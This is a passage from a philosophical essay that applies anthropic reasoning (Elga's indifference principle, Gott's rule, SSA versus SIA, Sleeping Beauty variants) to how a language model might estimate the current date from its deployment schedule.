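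To support the principle, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and however it lands, they make a duplicate of him. Al and the duplicate wake the next morning in the same state. Whoever wakes has four possibilities to consider: HA (heads, and I am Al), HD (heads, and I am the duplicate), TA and TD. Elga makes three claims about the waker's credences:

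1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that either HA or TD is true, is 10%.

TA is nine times as likely as HA by the second claim, and so is TD by the third, so TA and TD are equally likely. Together they add up to 90%, so each is 45%. HA is then 5%, and so is HD by the first claim. The waker's credence that he is Al is therefore 5% + 45% = 50%.

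The first two claims are easy to accept, because the researchers duplicate Al whichever way the coin lands. For the third, Elga changes the story so that only one person wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either HA or TD is true. He also knew beforehand that someone would wake in this state, so he has learned nothing about the coin and his credence in heads should still be 10%. If he instead trusted his memories of being Al, then anyone who woke in this experiment should be confident that the coin had landed heads, even though it does so only one time in ten.

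The third claim carries the whole argument. Suppose Al's credence that he is Al is *a*. Given the first two claims, his credence in heads, conditional on HA or TD, is

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

This is 10% only if *a* is 1/2. If *a* is 0.9, it is 50%. The third claim is therefore equivalent to the conclusion that Al should divide his credence equally, so the coma story has to convince anyone who doubts that conclusion.

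Elga admits that the result makes him somewhat uncomfortable. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as him and all facing torture if they surrender. The Force could then make thousands of its own, and Dr Evil could respond with millions, in what Elga calls a brain race. Something similar could happen with a language model. If a company planned to run it on one prompt a million times in 2026 and a billion times in 2028, then a run in 2026 that knew the plan and got that prompt should be almost certain that it was 2028. It would be wrong, but the same reasoning would give the right year in more than 99.9% of the runs. An outsider who could send enough prompts could deliberately shift the estimate.

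### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, first points out that Elga's principle is too weak. In one case, Leslie, like O'Leary, is locked in a car. She has also discovered a new element, and knows only that its half-life is between one and two nanoseconds. A centred world specifies everything, including the exact half-life, and she gives each exact value a credence of zero. All her centred worlds therefore have the same credence, zero, even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second waking.

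Weatherson repairs the principle by applying it to less specific descriptions. Two descriptions deserve equal credence if each fits at most one position in any world, both fit positions in exactly the same worlds, and those positions feel the same. A language model needs this version because its information may include the schedule but leave countless other facts open. "The run that started first" and "the run that started second" meet the conditions if that information establishes that both runs take place.

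Another of Weatherson's cases relies on the fact that we can't always tell slightly different things apart. A thousand copies of a woman called Dakota sit in rooms whose colours go all the way round the colour circle. No copy can distinguish her room from the next, so Indifference seems to require each to give neighbouring rooms equal credence, and therefore, by small steps, to give all the rooms equal credence. But a woman who sees green walls can be sure that she is not in the red room. Weatherson allows that Elga has two good answers, which are to deny that neighbouring colours are indistinguishable, or to count two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same positions. The problem does not arise for language models that take text, because two prompts either consist of the same symbols or don't.

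Indifference also conflicts with countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of countably many exclusive alternatives is true is the sum of their probabilities. If Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg where she can't see it, Indifference requires her credence in each particular number to be zero, although she is certain that she has some number. The problem is worse if he also makes the duplicates immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan should then be certain, given any particular number on her left leg, that the one on the right is larger, and given any particular number on her right leg, that the one on the left is at least as large.

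This difficulty doesn't arise for a known schedule of 100 million runs. But Weatherson also has a version that requires only the possibility of infinitely many duplicates. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him and rolls once for both. He keeps releasing each group and making a new one twice as large until he rolls a six. Each person has a one in six chance of being tortured on their group's roll, yet however many people Dr Evil ends up making, he tortures more than half of them. This conflict could matter for a model whose number of runs is uncertain and has no upper limit.

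Weatherson's main objection to Indifference is that it confuses uncertainty with risk, a distinction he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Someone who wonders what copper will cost in twenty years faces uncertainty, because he has no basis for any precise probability. Weatherson thinks O'Leary faces uncertainty about the time. O'Leary should treat 1:00 and 2:00 alike, but he can do that without giving each a credence of 1/2. His state of mind could be a set of probability functions in which the credence for each hour ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1.

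He uses the same distinction against the coma story. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back in a race. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed on two is 1/6, but she has no definite credence that horse two won. Then she hears Mack celebrating, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Weatherson thinks that her credence about the die should become as indefinite as her credence about the horse. When Al wakes in the coma story, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite credence that he is Al, he no longer has one in heads either. Weatherson adds that Al wakes to various sights, pains and stray thoughts, and can't be sure that they have no bearing on who he is.

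These objections are weaker against a run with a known schedule than against Al. By assumption, all the runs being compared start with the same evidence, and there are no stray sensations that might be more common in one run than another. The horse race also differs from the schedule because Jane does not know facts about the horses, such as which is fastest, that could make any of the six probabilities wrong. When the schedule is known, no further fact about the world would make one position likelier than another.

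Indefinite credences would also leave a model unable to draw some obvious conclusions. Suppose that 99 million of its runs are in 2026 and one million are in 2027. On Weatherson's account, one claim is more probable than another only if every probability function in the model's set gives it a higher probability. The symmetry he requires allows a set in which some functions put nearly all the credence on the 2027 runs. A model with that set could not conclude that it was more likely to be running in 2026 than in 2027.

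Weatherson's symmetry requirement suggests an estimate for a run that has to give one number. He requires that if a function is in the set, every function that rearranges its credences among the positions is in the set too. The average of all these functions gives every position the same credence. So a run that accepts his view could still use *n*(*t*)/*N* as its working estimate, though it would not regard the number as a well-grounded probability.

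Another critic could deny that all the runs have the same evidence. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what the person knows. Perhaps a run that correctly assumes the year is 2026 knows that it is, while a run in 2027 that makes the same assumption does not. Even if that is right, it doesn't give the model a better method, because both runs will produce the same estimate, so a method that gives the right year in 2026 will give the wrong one in 2027.

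### Counting runs or counting days

A simpler estimate, which requires only the release and retirement dates, would give each day of the deployment the same credence. In the example, each quarter would get 0.25, and the mean date would be 14 months after the cutoff instead of 12.5.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar assumption famous. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves repeats Gott's story of thinking of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott had no reason to think that his visit came at a special time in the Wall's history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of it. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years,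 and it came down 20 years later.

Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(*k* + 1) that something will last at least *k* times as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) prefers a case that is easier to interpret, in which anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again.

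Gott estimates an unknown lifespan from a known age, whereas a model that knows its schedule of runs estimates an unknown age from a known lifespan. Both estimates depend on whether the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifespan. In the example, a day picked at random from a retired model's records has a 25% chance of falling in the first quarter after release, but a conversation picked at random has a 40% chance. A run is like the randomly picked conversation, because it takes place when someone sends a prompt, and people send more prompts in some months than in others.

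Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, makes the same point about people. Gott's argument can use any measure of how much of history has passed, such as years or the number of people born so far. A randomly chosen person is equally likely to hold any position in the order of births, but not equally likely to live at any date. In an exponentially growing population, most of the people who measure the age of their civilisation live near its end. If a model's use declines, its runs are instead concentrated near the beginning of its deployment. In the example, the middle run, number 50 million, comes 12 months after the cutoff, two months before the middle of the deployment.

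Lacki also warns that such estimates can be reported in a way that is valid but unhelpful. In his parable, a teacher argues that we are unlikely to live at the exact centre of history. About 109 billion people have been born so far, so the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. The reasoning is as valid as Gott's, but it leaves open both immediate extinction and an endless future. Similarly, the model in the example could be 95% confident that the date does not fall in a certain two-week period about four months after release, which would be correct but unhelpful. Giving a credence for each quarter avoids the problem.

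Caves objects that Gott's rule ignores what we know about the thing in question. To show this, he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and selected the six that were over ten years old. As The New York Times reported, Gott's formula gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Few dogs live past 20, and Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour.

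In a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) argues that both usual derivations of the rule are flawed. Assuming that we don't observe at a special time does lead to a version of the rule, but that version doesn't justify any prediction from a known age. A random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of a lifespan only while we know nothing else about it. Once we learn that a dog is 12, we also have to consider how likely dogs are to reach various ages.

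A calculation by Lacki shows what Gott's rule assumes. Suppose that before learning how many people have been born, we think a total of *T* has a probability proportional to 1/*T*. If our place in the order of births is random, the chance of any particular place is 1/*T*. Multiplying the two gives a new probability proportional to 1/*T*², and so an even chance that the total will be at least double the number so far, as in Gott's rule. That starting assumption may be reasonable for something whose scale is completely unknown, but not for dogs. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Kierland and Monton (2005) accept that some details of Gott's argument are wrong, but defend the idea that, in many circumstances, the longer a process has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

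When the schedule of runs is known, estimating the date does not require Gott's inference from age to future duration, so Caves's 2008 argument against that inference does not affect the estimate. His objection to ignoring information does apply to weighting every day equally, because equal weights ignore how many runs occur each day. If only the release and retirement dates are known, equal weights are a sensible first guess, but using them amounts to assuming that use is steady.

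### What to count as one run

Developers can measure the use of a model in several units, and the choice of unit can change the estimate. The smallest unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. A model produces its output one token at a time, and each token takes a separate computation, called a forward pass. A short answer may take a hundred tokens, while a long task, such as writing and testing a program, may take a million.

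Suppose people in the example start giving the model longer tasks, so that the average number of tokens per run in the four quarters is in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 4. The total tokens per quarter are then in the ratio 40 : 30 : 40 : 40. If the model weighted every token equally, the mean date would move from 4.5 to 6.1 months after release, slightly later than the 6 months that come from weighting days equally.

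Both 4.5 and 6.1 are right, but for reasoners with different information. For simplicity, suppose that all runs in the first two quarters are 1,000 tokens long, those in the third are 2,000 and those in the fourth are 4,000. The following table gives the number of tokens, in billions, at each stage of a run.

| Stage of the run | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Mean date, months after release |
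|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Second 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Last 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10.5 |
| All stages | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 6.1 |

At the start of a run, the model should count every run once, whatever its length, which gives a mean of 4.5 months. If it is still working after 1,000 tokens, it can rule out the first two quarters. The figure of 6.1 would suit a reasoner that had no idea how far into a run it was, but a model has that information. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how each forward pass uses stored results from all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the pass at the 101st token has 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions. Two stages of the same run are therefore not similar in Elga's sense. Real runs vary in length within each quarter, so a long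 run would make a late date more likely without proving it.

A conversation is a better unit to count than a token, but it may not have a single date, because a user can ask a question in March and return to the conversation in June. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a computer can pause a model for any length of time between two tokens without affecting what it produces next. To estimate the date of a reply, a model should therefore count the occasions on which it has to continue the exact text that precedes the reply. For the first reply, this is the same as counting conversations. For the tenth, the model should count only conversations that reach a tenth reply, each at the date of that reply.

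Sometimes a developer has a model answer one prompt several times in parallel and keeps the best answer. This doesn't change the estimate if it happens equally often throughout the deployment. But suppose every prompt in the fourth quarter of the example gets four parallel answers. If each answer counts separately, the quarters have weights of 40, 30, 20 and 40, and the mean rises from 4.5 to 5.9 months after release. Indifference supports counting them separately, because each answer is a separate process that could be mistaken about the date. The argument is less clear for the moment before the first token, because software can process the prompt once and share the result among all four answers. Someone who cares only about the answers that users see would count only the one that is kept.

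Counting chips would be a poor substitute for counting conversations. Shiller (2025) explains in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that clusters of processors often interleave the computations for many replies. Beckmann and Butlin add that a single conversation may move between data centres in New York, Texas and California from one step to the next. If engineers later served four times as many conversations on each chip, a count of chips would give the later months a quarter of their proper weight, although the conversations themselves had not changed.

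### What a model's "I" refers to

The unit might seem to depend on what a model is. Shanahan lists several things a model's "I" could refer to: the abstract model (its design and weights); the running process that produced the word; all the instances running at the same time; the instance serving this user; or a single conversation that can be paused and resumed. He argues that we don't have to choose among them. A model that tells a user "I am still learning" must mean something that outlasts the conversation. If the user then complains about a remark from another chat window, the model can properly deny having made it.

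Others do choose. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify the speaker with one model's part in one conversation. If a company's software switches models halfway through a conversation, Chalmers would say that the user is still talking to the same entity, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new one has taken over. They report that Jonathan Birch thinks the connection between successive forward passes is too weak for anything to persist through a conversation. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels of analysis for counting these systems.

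Most of these disagreements have little effect on the date. Even if every forward pass is a separate candidate, as on Birch's view, the model should still count runs rather than tokens. A forward pass has information about how much text precedes it, so it should be compared only with passes that follow the same text, and counting those is the same as counting runs. If a conversation changes models, the new model should count the conversations it takes over at that point, whether or not the change creates a new entity.

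Identifying the "I" with the weights, by contrast, would make a large difference. If the individual marked in a centred world is the model as a whole, then a thousand simultaneous runs share one individual and one time, and so form only one centred world. A busy hour would get no more credence than a quiet one. This would give the same result as weighting days equally, and the mean date in the example would go back to 14 months after the cutoff.

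But Indifference applies to positions with the same evidence, and the model as a whole has no single body of evidence at any one time. One user has just told it about an election, while another has sent it only a word to translate. Beckmann and Butlin face this problem when they consider a view on which a single assistant is present on all the servers that run a model. They accept that such a mind would have many independent branches, and that two branches could believe contradictory things because users had told them different things. A branch estimating the date has to use its own evidence and compare itself with other branches that have the same evidence, which again means counting runs.

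How a model describes itself should not affect which estimate is correct either, because it does not affect how many people send the model a prompt each month. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to identify with different things, including their weights, a single instance or their whole family of models, and looked for changes in behaviour. Such training could affect which estimate a model gives. Even if a model identifies with its family, later members have newer training data, so their runs are not in the same position as its own. The question of whether a model should still count other models or people among the observers it might have been matters mainly when the number of runs is uncertain.

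### Runs before release and after retirement

Developers run a finished model many times before releasing it, to measure its abilities and look for dangerous behaviour. Suppose the example also includes 20 million of these test runs. If they count, they get 20/120, or one sixth, of the credence, and the four quarters after release get 1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. If the tests take place a month before release on average, the mean date moves from 4.5 to about 3.6 months after release.

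By Elga's principle, a test run counts if it starts in the same state as a run for a user. Many do, because testers often copy real requests. If a test's prompt identifies it as a test, it does not count for a run whose prompt is an ordinary e-mail. A model's confidence that someone is testing it should depend on such signs in the prompt. Runs during training differ because the weights are still changing, and an early version may respond differently to the same text. Researchers may also keep using a model after its retirement. A few thousand such runs a month would hardly affect the mean in the example, but with them no date after retirement would have a credence of exactly zero.

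Two of Anthropic's models illustrate how much these choices matter. The release and retirement dates are real, but the division of runs comes from the example. The earliest retirement date Anthropic has given for Claude Fable 5 is 9 June 2027, exactly a year after its release. If Anthropic retires it that day, the mean date is in late October 2026 when one counts runs, in late September when one adds the test runs, and on about 9 December when one counts days.

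Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for a year from 5 August 2025. Only 41% of its days in service fell in 2025, but if its runs were spread over the four quarters as in the example, 59% of them took place that year. When the prompt gave no date, the model's best guess of the year should therefore have been 2025 based on the share of runs, or 2026 based on the share of days.

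## The estimate when the number of runs is uncertain

When a company releases a model, it seldom knows how long it will keep the model in service, and the model has even less information. Suppose a deployment will last either 12 or 36 months, both lengths are equally likely given everything the model learned in training, and customers run the model a million times a month. In one of these runs, the prompt contains no date, and the model has to estimate the probability that the run is in the first year of the deployment.

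If the deployment is short, every run is in the first year, and if it is long, a third of the runs are. Halfers and thirders agree on this but disagree about how much credence to give each length.

A halfer sees no reason to move from 1/2, because the model was going to have runs either way. The credence that it is the first year is then

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

A thirder lists the months in which the run might be taking place, 12 in the short deployment and 36 in the long one, and gives all 48 the same credence. The short deployment gets 12/48, or 1/4, and the credence that it is the first year is

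1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

The mean date is 12 months after release for the halfer and 15 months for the thirder.

Suppose the user mentions that the model was released less than a year ago. If both reasoners conditionalize in the ordinary way, the halfer's credence in the short deployment rises to (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4. The thirder's rises to (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, the same value that the evidence from training gave.

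### Two rules for weighing worlds

The halfer's figures follow from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from a set of observers, or moments of observers, called your reference class. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, identifies SSA as the shared premise of several disputed arguments in cosmology, game theory and the study of human extinction. The thirder's figures follow from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. A run of a language model can count as an observer here, whether or not it is conscious, because an observer only needs evidence and the possibility of being wrong about its position.

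Let P(*w*) be the credence that a world *w* deserves before a run takes account of the fact that it is running. Let *N*(*w*) be the number of members of the reference class in *w*, and *n*(*w*) the number of them that have exactly this run's evidence. The two rules are then:

- SSA: the credence in *w* is proportional to P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) / *N*(*w*)
- SIA: the credence in *w* is proportional to P(*w*) × *n*(*w*)

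Both rules then divide the credence in *w* equally among the *n*(*w*) positions. The rules agree if there is only one possible world, so the choice between them made no difference for a model with a known schedule.

In the example, the halfer's reference class consists of this model's runs. If all the runs get the same prompt, *n* equals *N* in both worlds, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay equal, as they were in the prior. Under SIA, the two worlds get weights of 12 million and 36 million.

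Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, uses the names slightly differently. He uses "SIA" only for multiplying each world's prior by *N*(*w*), and describes thirders as accepting both SSA and SIA. A thirder can therefore ignore the reference class, provided that it includes everyone who has the same evidence, because SIA multiplies by *N*(*w*) and SSA divides by it, which leaves only *n*(*w*).

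### The case for SSA, and the Doomsday argument

One argument for SSA concerns science in a large universe. Instruments fail and scientists make mistakes, so with enough laboratories on enough planets, someone will have obtained almost any wrong result. The fact that some observer made a given measurement is therefore no evidence that the measurement is right. Bostrom argues that we can learn from our own measurements only if we regard ourselves as randomly chosen observers. Most observers are not misled, so we can then conclude that we probably aren't either. A thirder can accept this argument too, because SIA as used here includes the same random choice.

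The argument for accepting SSA without SIA is that existing should not be such strong evidence about the size of the world. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) illustrates this with Extreme Sleeping Beauty, in which Beauty wakes on a million more days if the coin lands tails. A thirder's credence in heads is then 1/1,000,002. Beauty is almost certain that a fair coin lands tails only because she is awake, even if nobody has tossed it yet.

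SSA gives an equally awkward result once the date is known, the same one that makes Lewis's 2/3 hard to accept. Suppose the company will toss a fair coin at the end of the first year to decide between 12 and 36 months. During that year, a run that uses SSA and has the date will assign a probability of 3/4 to retirement at 12 months. Bostrom's case of Beauty the High Roller is more extreme. Someone will toss a coin ten times, and Beauty will wake on a million more days unless every toss lands heads. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand, but on Lewis's view, Beauty should be 99.8% confident of ten heads once she learns that this is her first waking.

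The Doomsday argument applies this reasoning to the human race. Neal reports that the philosopher John Leslie developed the argument and credited it to the physicist Brandon Carter. In Neal's version, you know that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. You think it equally likely that there will be 100 billion humans in all, because we destroy ourselves soon, or 100 trillion, because our descendants settle the galaxy. If you are a random member of the human race, the chance of having your place in the order of births is one in 100 billion in the first case and one in 100 trillion in the second. Your credence that we will settle the galaxy should therefore drop from 1/2 to about 1/1,000, even though the calculation uses no evidence about asteroids, wars or spacecraft.

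Leslie and Carter accept the conclusion. Neal thinks it must be wrong, partly because the same reasoning leads to other implausible conclusions. In one example, the 100 people of a village learn that theirs is the highest settlement on Earth, but they don't know whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the logic of the Doomsday argument, they should favour a few million by a factor of a thousand, because a random person is more likely to be among the 100 highest in a smaller population. The argument also implies that if we found that an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, our odds of settling the galaxy would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500.

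Lacki objects that the argument has little to do with beginnings or endings, because under SSA with a broad reference class, any particular place, of whatever kind, is less probable in a larger population. Applied consistently, the rule would count strongly against any theory that predicts a large population of other minds, and Lacki argues that this ends in solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. He adds that SSA can seem to give people influence over the past. Suppose that a drug trial is over but nobody has read the result, and a company commits to running a model a thousand times as much in total if the trial failed, with all the extra runs after the first year. If success and failure were equally likely, then given that it was in the first year, a run using SSA should assign a 99.9% probability to the drug having worked.

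SIA cancels the Doomsday argument's shift toward smaller populations. Under SIA, a world with 100 trillion people starts with a thousand times as much weight as one with 100 billion, then loses that factor when you learn your place in the order of births. In the deployment example, the thirder returns to 1/2 by the same cancellation, with a factor of three.

### The case for SIA, and the Presumptuous Philosopher

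Neal's best argument for the thirder's answer is a story that involves no drug and no duplicates. A sailor stays with a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not yet read. You are his child, and you know all this but have never seen the book. Your mother was certain to have a child by him if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then find the book and see that your city comes first, you know you would have been born either way, so your credence in heads should rise to 1/2. Learning that it is the first year changes the credence about the run in the same way.

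A halfer might object that the sailor's two possible children are different people, whereas Beauty's wakings all belong to her. Neal answers by introducing a "companion", an outside observer who has the same information as the reasoner and can check the reasoning. Beauty's companion is a prince who wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he wakes and finds her awake too, his credence in heads should be 1/3, because he had only an even chance of finding her awake if the coin landed heads. He can tell her this, and Neal sees no reason why she should disagree.

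Suppose a monitoring program starts a million times a month for all 36 months, without access to the date or memory of earlier starts, and each time checks whether a run of the model is under way. The number of monitors is the same in both worlds, so halfers and thirders agree on what credence a monitor should have. A monitor has a 1/3 chance of finding a run if the deployment is short and is certain to find one if it is long, so a monitor that finds a run should have a credence of 3/4 in the long deployment. If the monitor and the run then share all their information, it is hard to see why the run should keep a credence of 1/2.

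Some halfers accept the disagreement. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) describes John Pittard's version of halfing, on which two participants in an experiment can have the same information, talk freely and still rationally hold different credences. Pittard defends this as a feature of questions that depend on one's perspective. That may be acceptable in a debate about consciousness, but the length of a deployment is an ordinary fact about the world that the monitor and the run can both look up later.

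The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. In this thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence favors neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is about a trillion times more likely to be true. The philosopher has merely applied SIA, and would still believe the second theory after almost any experimental result, since the chance of a faulty experiment is far greater than one in a trillion.

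A model could be presumptuous about its own popularity. Suppose that a run thinks there is a 99% chance of ordinary use and a 1% chance that, many years from now, people will revive the model and use it so heavily that its total number of runs is a thousand times greater. Under SIA, the second possibility gets a credence of

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91

Nearly all the runs in that world take place after the revival, so the run should be about 91% confident that it is already in that distant period. Worse, the calculation may have no answer. If the prior probability of a deployment lasting *n* months falls off as 1/*n*², SIA multiplies it by *n*, which gives weights that fall off as 1/*n*. The sum of these weights is infinite, so they can't be scaled into credences that add up to 1.

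One reply is that SSA leads to equally extreme confidence. A halfer in Extreme Sleeping Beauty who learns that it is Monday has a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,002 in heads. *The unpresumptuous philosopher*, a LessWrong post, argues that the two positions on that case are equally unintuitive, so extreme confidence isn't an objection to SIA alone. Lacki, who rejects both rules, calls the Doomsday argument a Presumptuous Philosopher problem in the opposite direction. He points out that nobody starts out believing a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100 and then moves to even odds on learning the date.

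Neal replies by separating two versions of the story. In the first, the theories disagree about how large the universe is, and he thinks our intuitions about that are too unreliable to settle anything. In the second, they agree about its size but disagree about how densely observers fill it. His example of the second is a theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik, on which planets like the Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. If that region is a tenth of the places where planets could otherwise form, SIA makes the theory ten times less likely before anyone has measured where the Sun is. Finding that the Sun lies in the region then makes the theory ten times more likely, which restores the original odds. Neal thinks companions from elsewhere in the galaxy would confirm this reasoning.

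The deployment example belongs with Marochnik's theory. The calendar has the same 36 months for either deployment length, and only the number of those months that contain runs differs. So favoring the longer deployment by a factor of three is much easier to defend than the philosopher's factor of a trillion. The revival case is also of this kind, but its result depends almost entirely on the 1%. A model that uses SIA has to be careful about the probabilities it gives to enormous future use, because small errors in them cause large errors in the estimated date.

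### Keeping one half at both stages

Double halfers try to avoid both problems. In the example, they assign a credence of 1/2 to the short deployment both before and after the run learns that it is in the first year.

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, gives a general rule with this result, which he calls compartmentalized conditionalization. It starts from fixed priors, like those in Dorr's account, and has three steps:

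1. Eliminate every position that conflicts with your present evidence.
2. Divide your credence among the worlds that still have at least one position left, in proportion to the priors of those worlds.
3. Divide each world's share among its remaining positions, in proportion to their priors.

If evidence shows that the run is in the first year, step 1 eliminates the last 24 months of the long deployment. Its first 12 months remain, so both worlds are still possible, and step 2 still gives each a probability of 1/2. The long deployment's 1/2 is now divided among 12 months instead of 36.

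Meacham's main argument for the rule is that the passage of time alone should not change our opinions about what the world is like. Suppose you have a small credence that you live in a world where machines keep creating brains in vats, each in exactly the state you are in. If you follow Elga, Meacham argues, that credence should grow with the number of brains, until you are nearly certain that you live in such a world. Lewis's view has the opposite problem. Suppose scientists create a batch of such brains every second and destroy them half a second later. Each destruction lowers your credence that this is happening, until that credence approaches zero. Under the compartmentalized rule, a world keeps its share of your credence as long as it contains at least one position like yours.

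The drawback is that a double halfer's conditional credence can differ from what it believes after learning the condition. Before the user's remark, its credence in the short deployment, given that it is the first year, is 3/4, by the same division as the SSA user's. After the remark, its credence in the short deployment is 1/2. Normally we can use a conditional credence as a plan for what to believe if we learn the condition, but double halfers can't rely on this when the evidence is about their own position.

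Bostrom tries to close the gap by distinguishing more positions. Someone who has learned the date is in a different state from someone who hasn't, so the two occupy different positions in the same world. The earlier 3/4 was the credence in a short deployment given that one is in the first year *and does not know it*. Nobody who has learned the date satisfies that description, so Bostrom concludes that the change to 1/2 doesn't violate conditionalization. Titelbaum replies that the extra information makes no difference. If Beauty is certain that someone will tell her the day at each waking, she learns from "someone has told me" only that some time has passed. When Titelbaum adds this information to his model of her beliefs, her credence in heads still rises after the announcement.

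Other costs appear when the coin in question is today's coin. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, discusses a case that Titelbaum published in 2012, in which the experimenters toss a coin on both days but only Monday's toss matters. The deployment example has a counterpart. Suppose the company tosses a coin every year, and heads in the first year means retirement after 12 months, while the later tosses have no effect. A double halfer's credence that *this year's* toss lands heads is

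1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The three terms are for a short deployment, the first year of a long one, and its other two years. With SIA's weights, the same sum is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2, as expected for a fair coin. Joel Pust has argued that this is not a problem only for halfers. Ackermans disagrees, because double halfers have to let the known chance fix their credence about Monday's toss but not about today's, while thirders don't have to treat the two differently.

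Conitzer's counterexample is the most damaging, because the number of wakings is fixed. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and the experimenters toss two fair coins, showing her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She sees heads, but can't tell which day it is or which coin she is looking at. Her credence that the two coins match should surely still be 1/2, as it was on Sunday, because the result of one fair coin gives no evidence about whether another matches it. Under the double halfer's rule, seeing heads eliminates only the world with two tails. The other three worlds stay equally likely, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence falls to 1/3.

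Her credence would also have become 1/3 if she had seen tails. So she knows on Sunday what her credence will be on both days, and that it will return to 1/2 as soon as someone tells her the day. She is given no drug between having a credence of 1/3 and returning to 1/2. A language model could be in this situation if a shop reported each month's sales to it with a single word, "up" or "down". After either word, the rule would have it estimate that sales probably moved in the opposite direction in the other month.

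Conitzer points out that a halfer can avoid this problem by treating the present waking as a random choice from all the wakings in the actual world. Seeing heads is then certain if both coins landed heads and has a 1/2 chance if they differ, so after seeing heads, the probability that both landed heads is 1/2. But this is SSA, so the halfer must again accept Lewis's position and the disagreement between companions.

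### Other observers in the reference class

So far the halfer's reference class has contained only the runs of one model. SSA gives different answers if it contains anyone else.

Suppose that we add outside observers, such as people or runs of other models, equal in number to 36 months of this model's runs. None of them has this run's evidence. In the world with the short deployment, 12 of the 48 months' worth of observers are runs of this model, so a random observer has a 1/4 chance of being one. In the world with the long deployment, the chance is 36/72, or 1/2. Being a run of this model is now evidence for the long deployment, by a factor of two, and its credence rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the outsiders amount to *m* months of runs, the credence in the long deployment is

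(36 + 3*m*) / (72 + 4*m*)

| Outside observers, in months of runs | Long deployment | First year | Short deployment, once the run knows it is the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 360 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ever more | approaches 0.75 | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0.50 |

The final row gives SIA's figures. With enough outsiders, the two deployments have almost the same total number of observers, so dividing by *N*(*w*) no longer favours either. Neal gets the same effect in Sleeping Beauty. If Beauty and the prince include each other's wakings, her credence in heads is 2/5, and if they include all human wakings, it is almost exactly 1/3.

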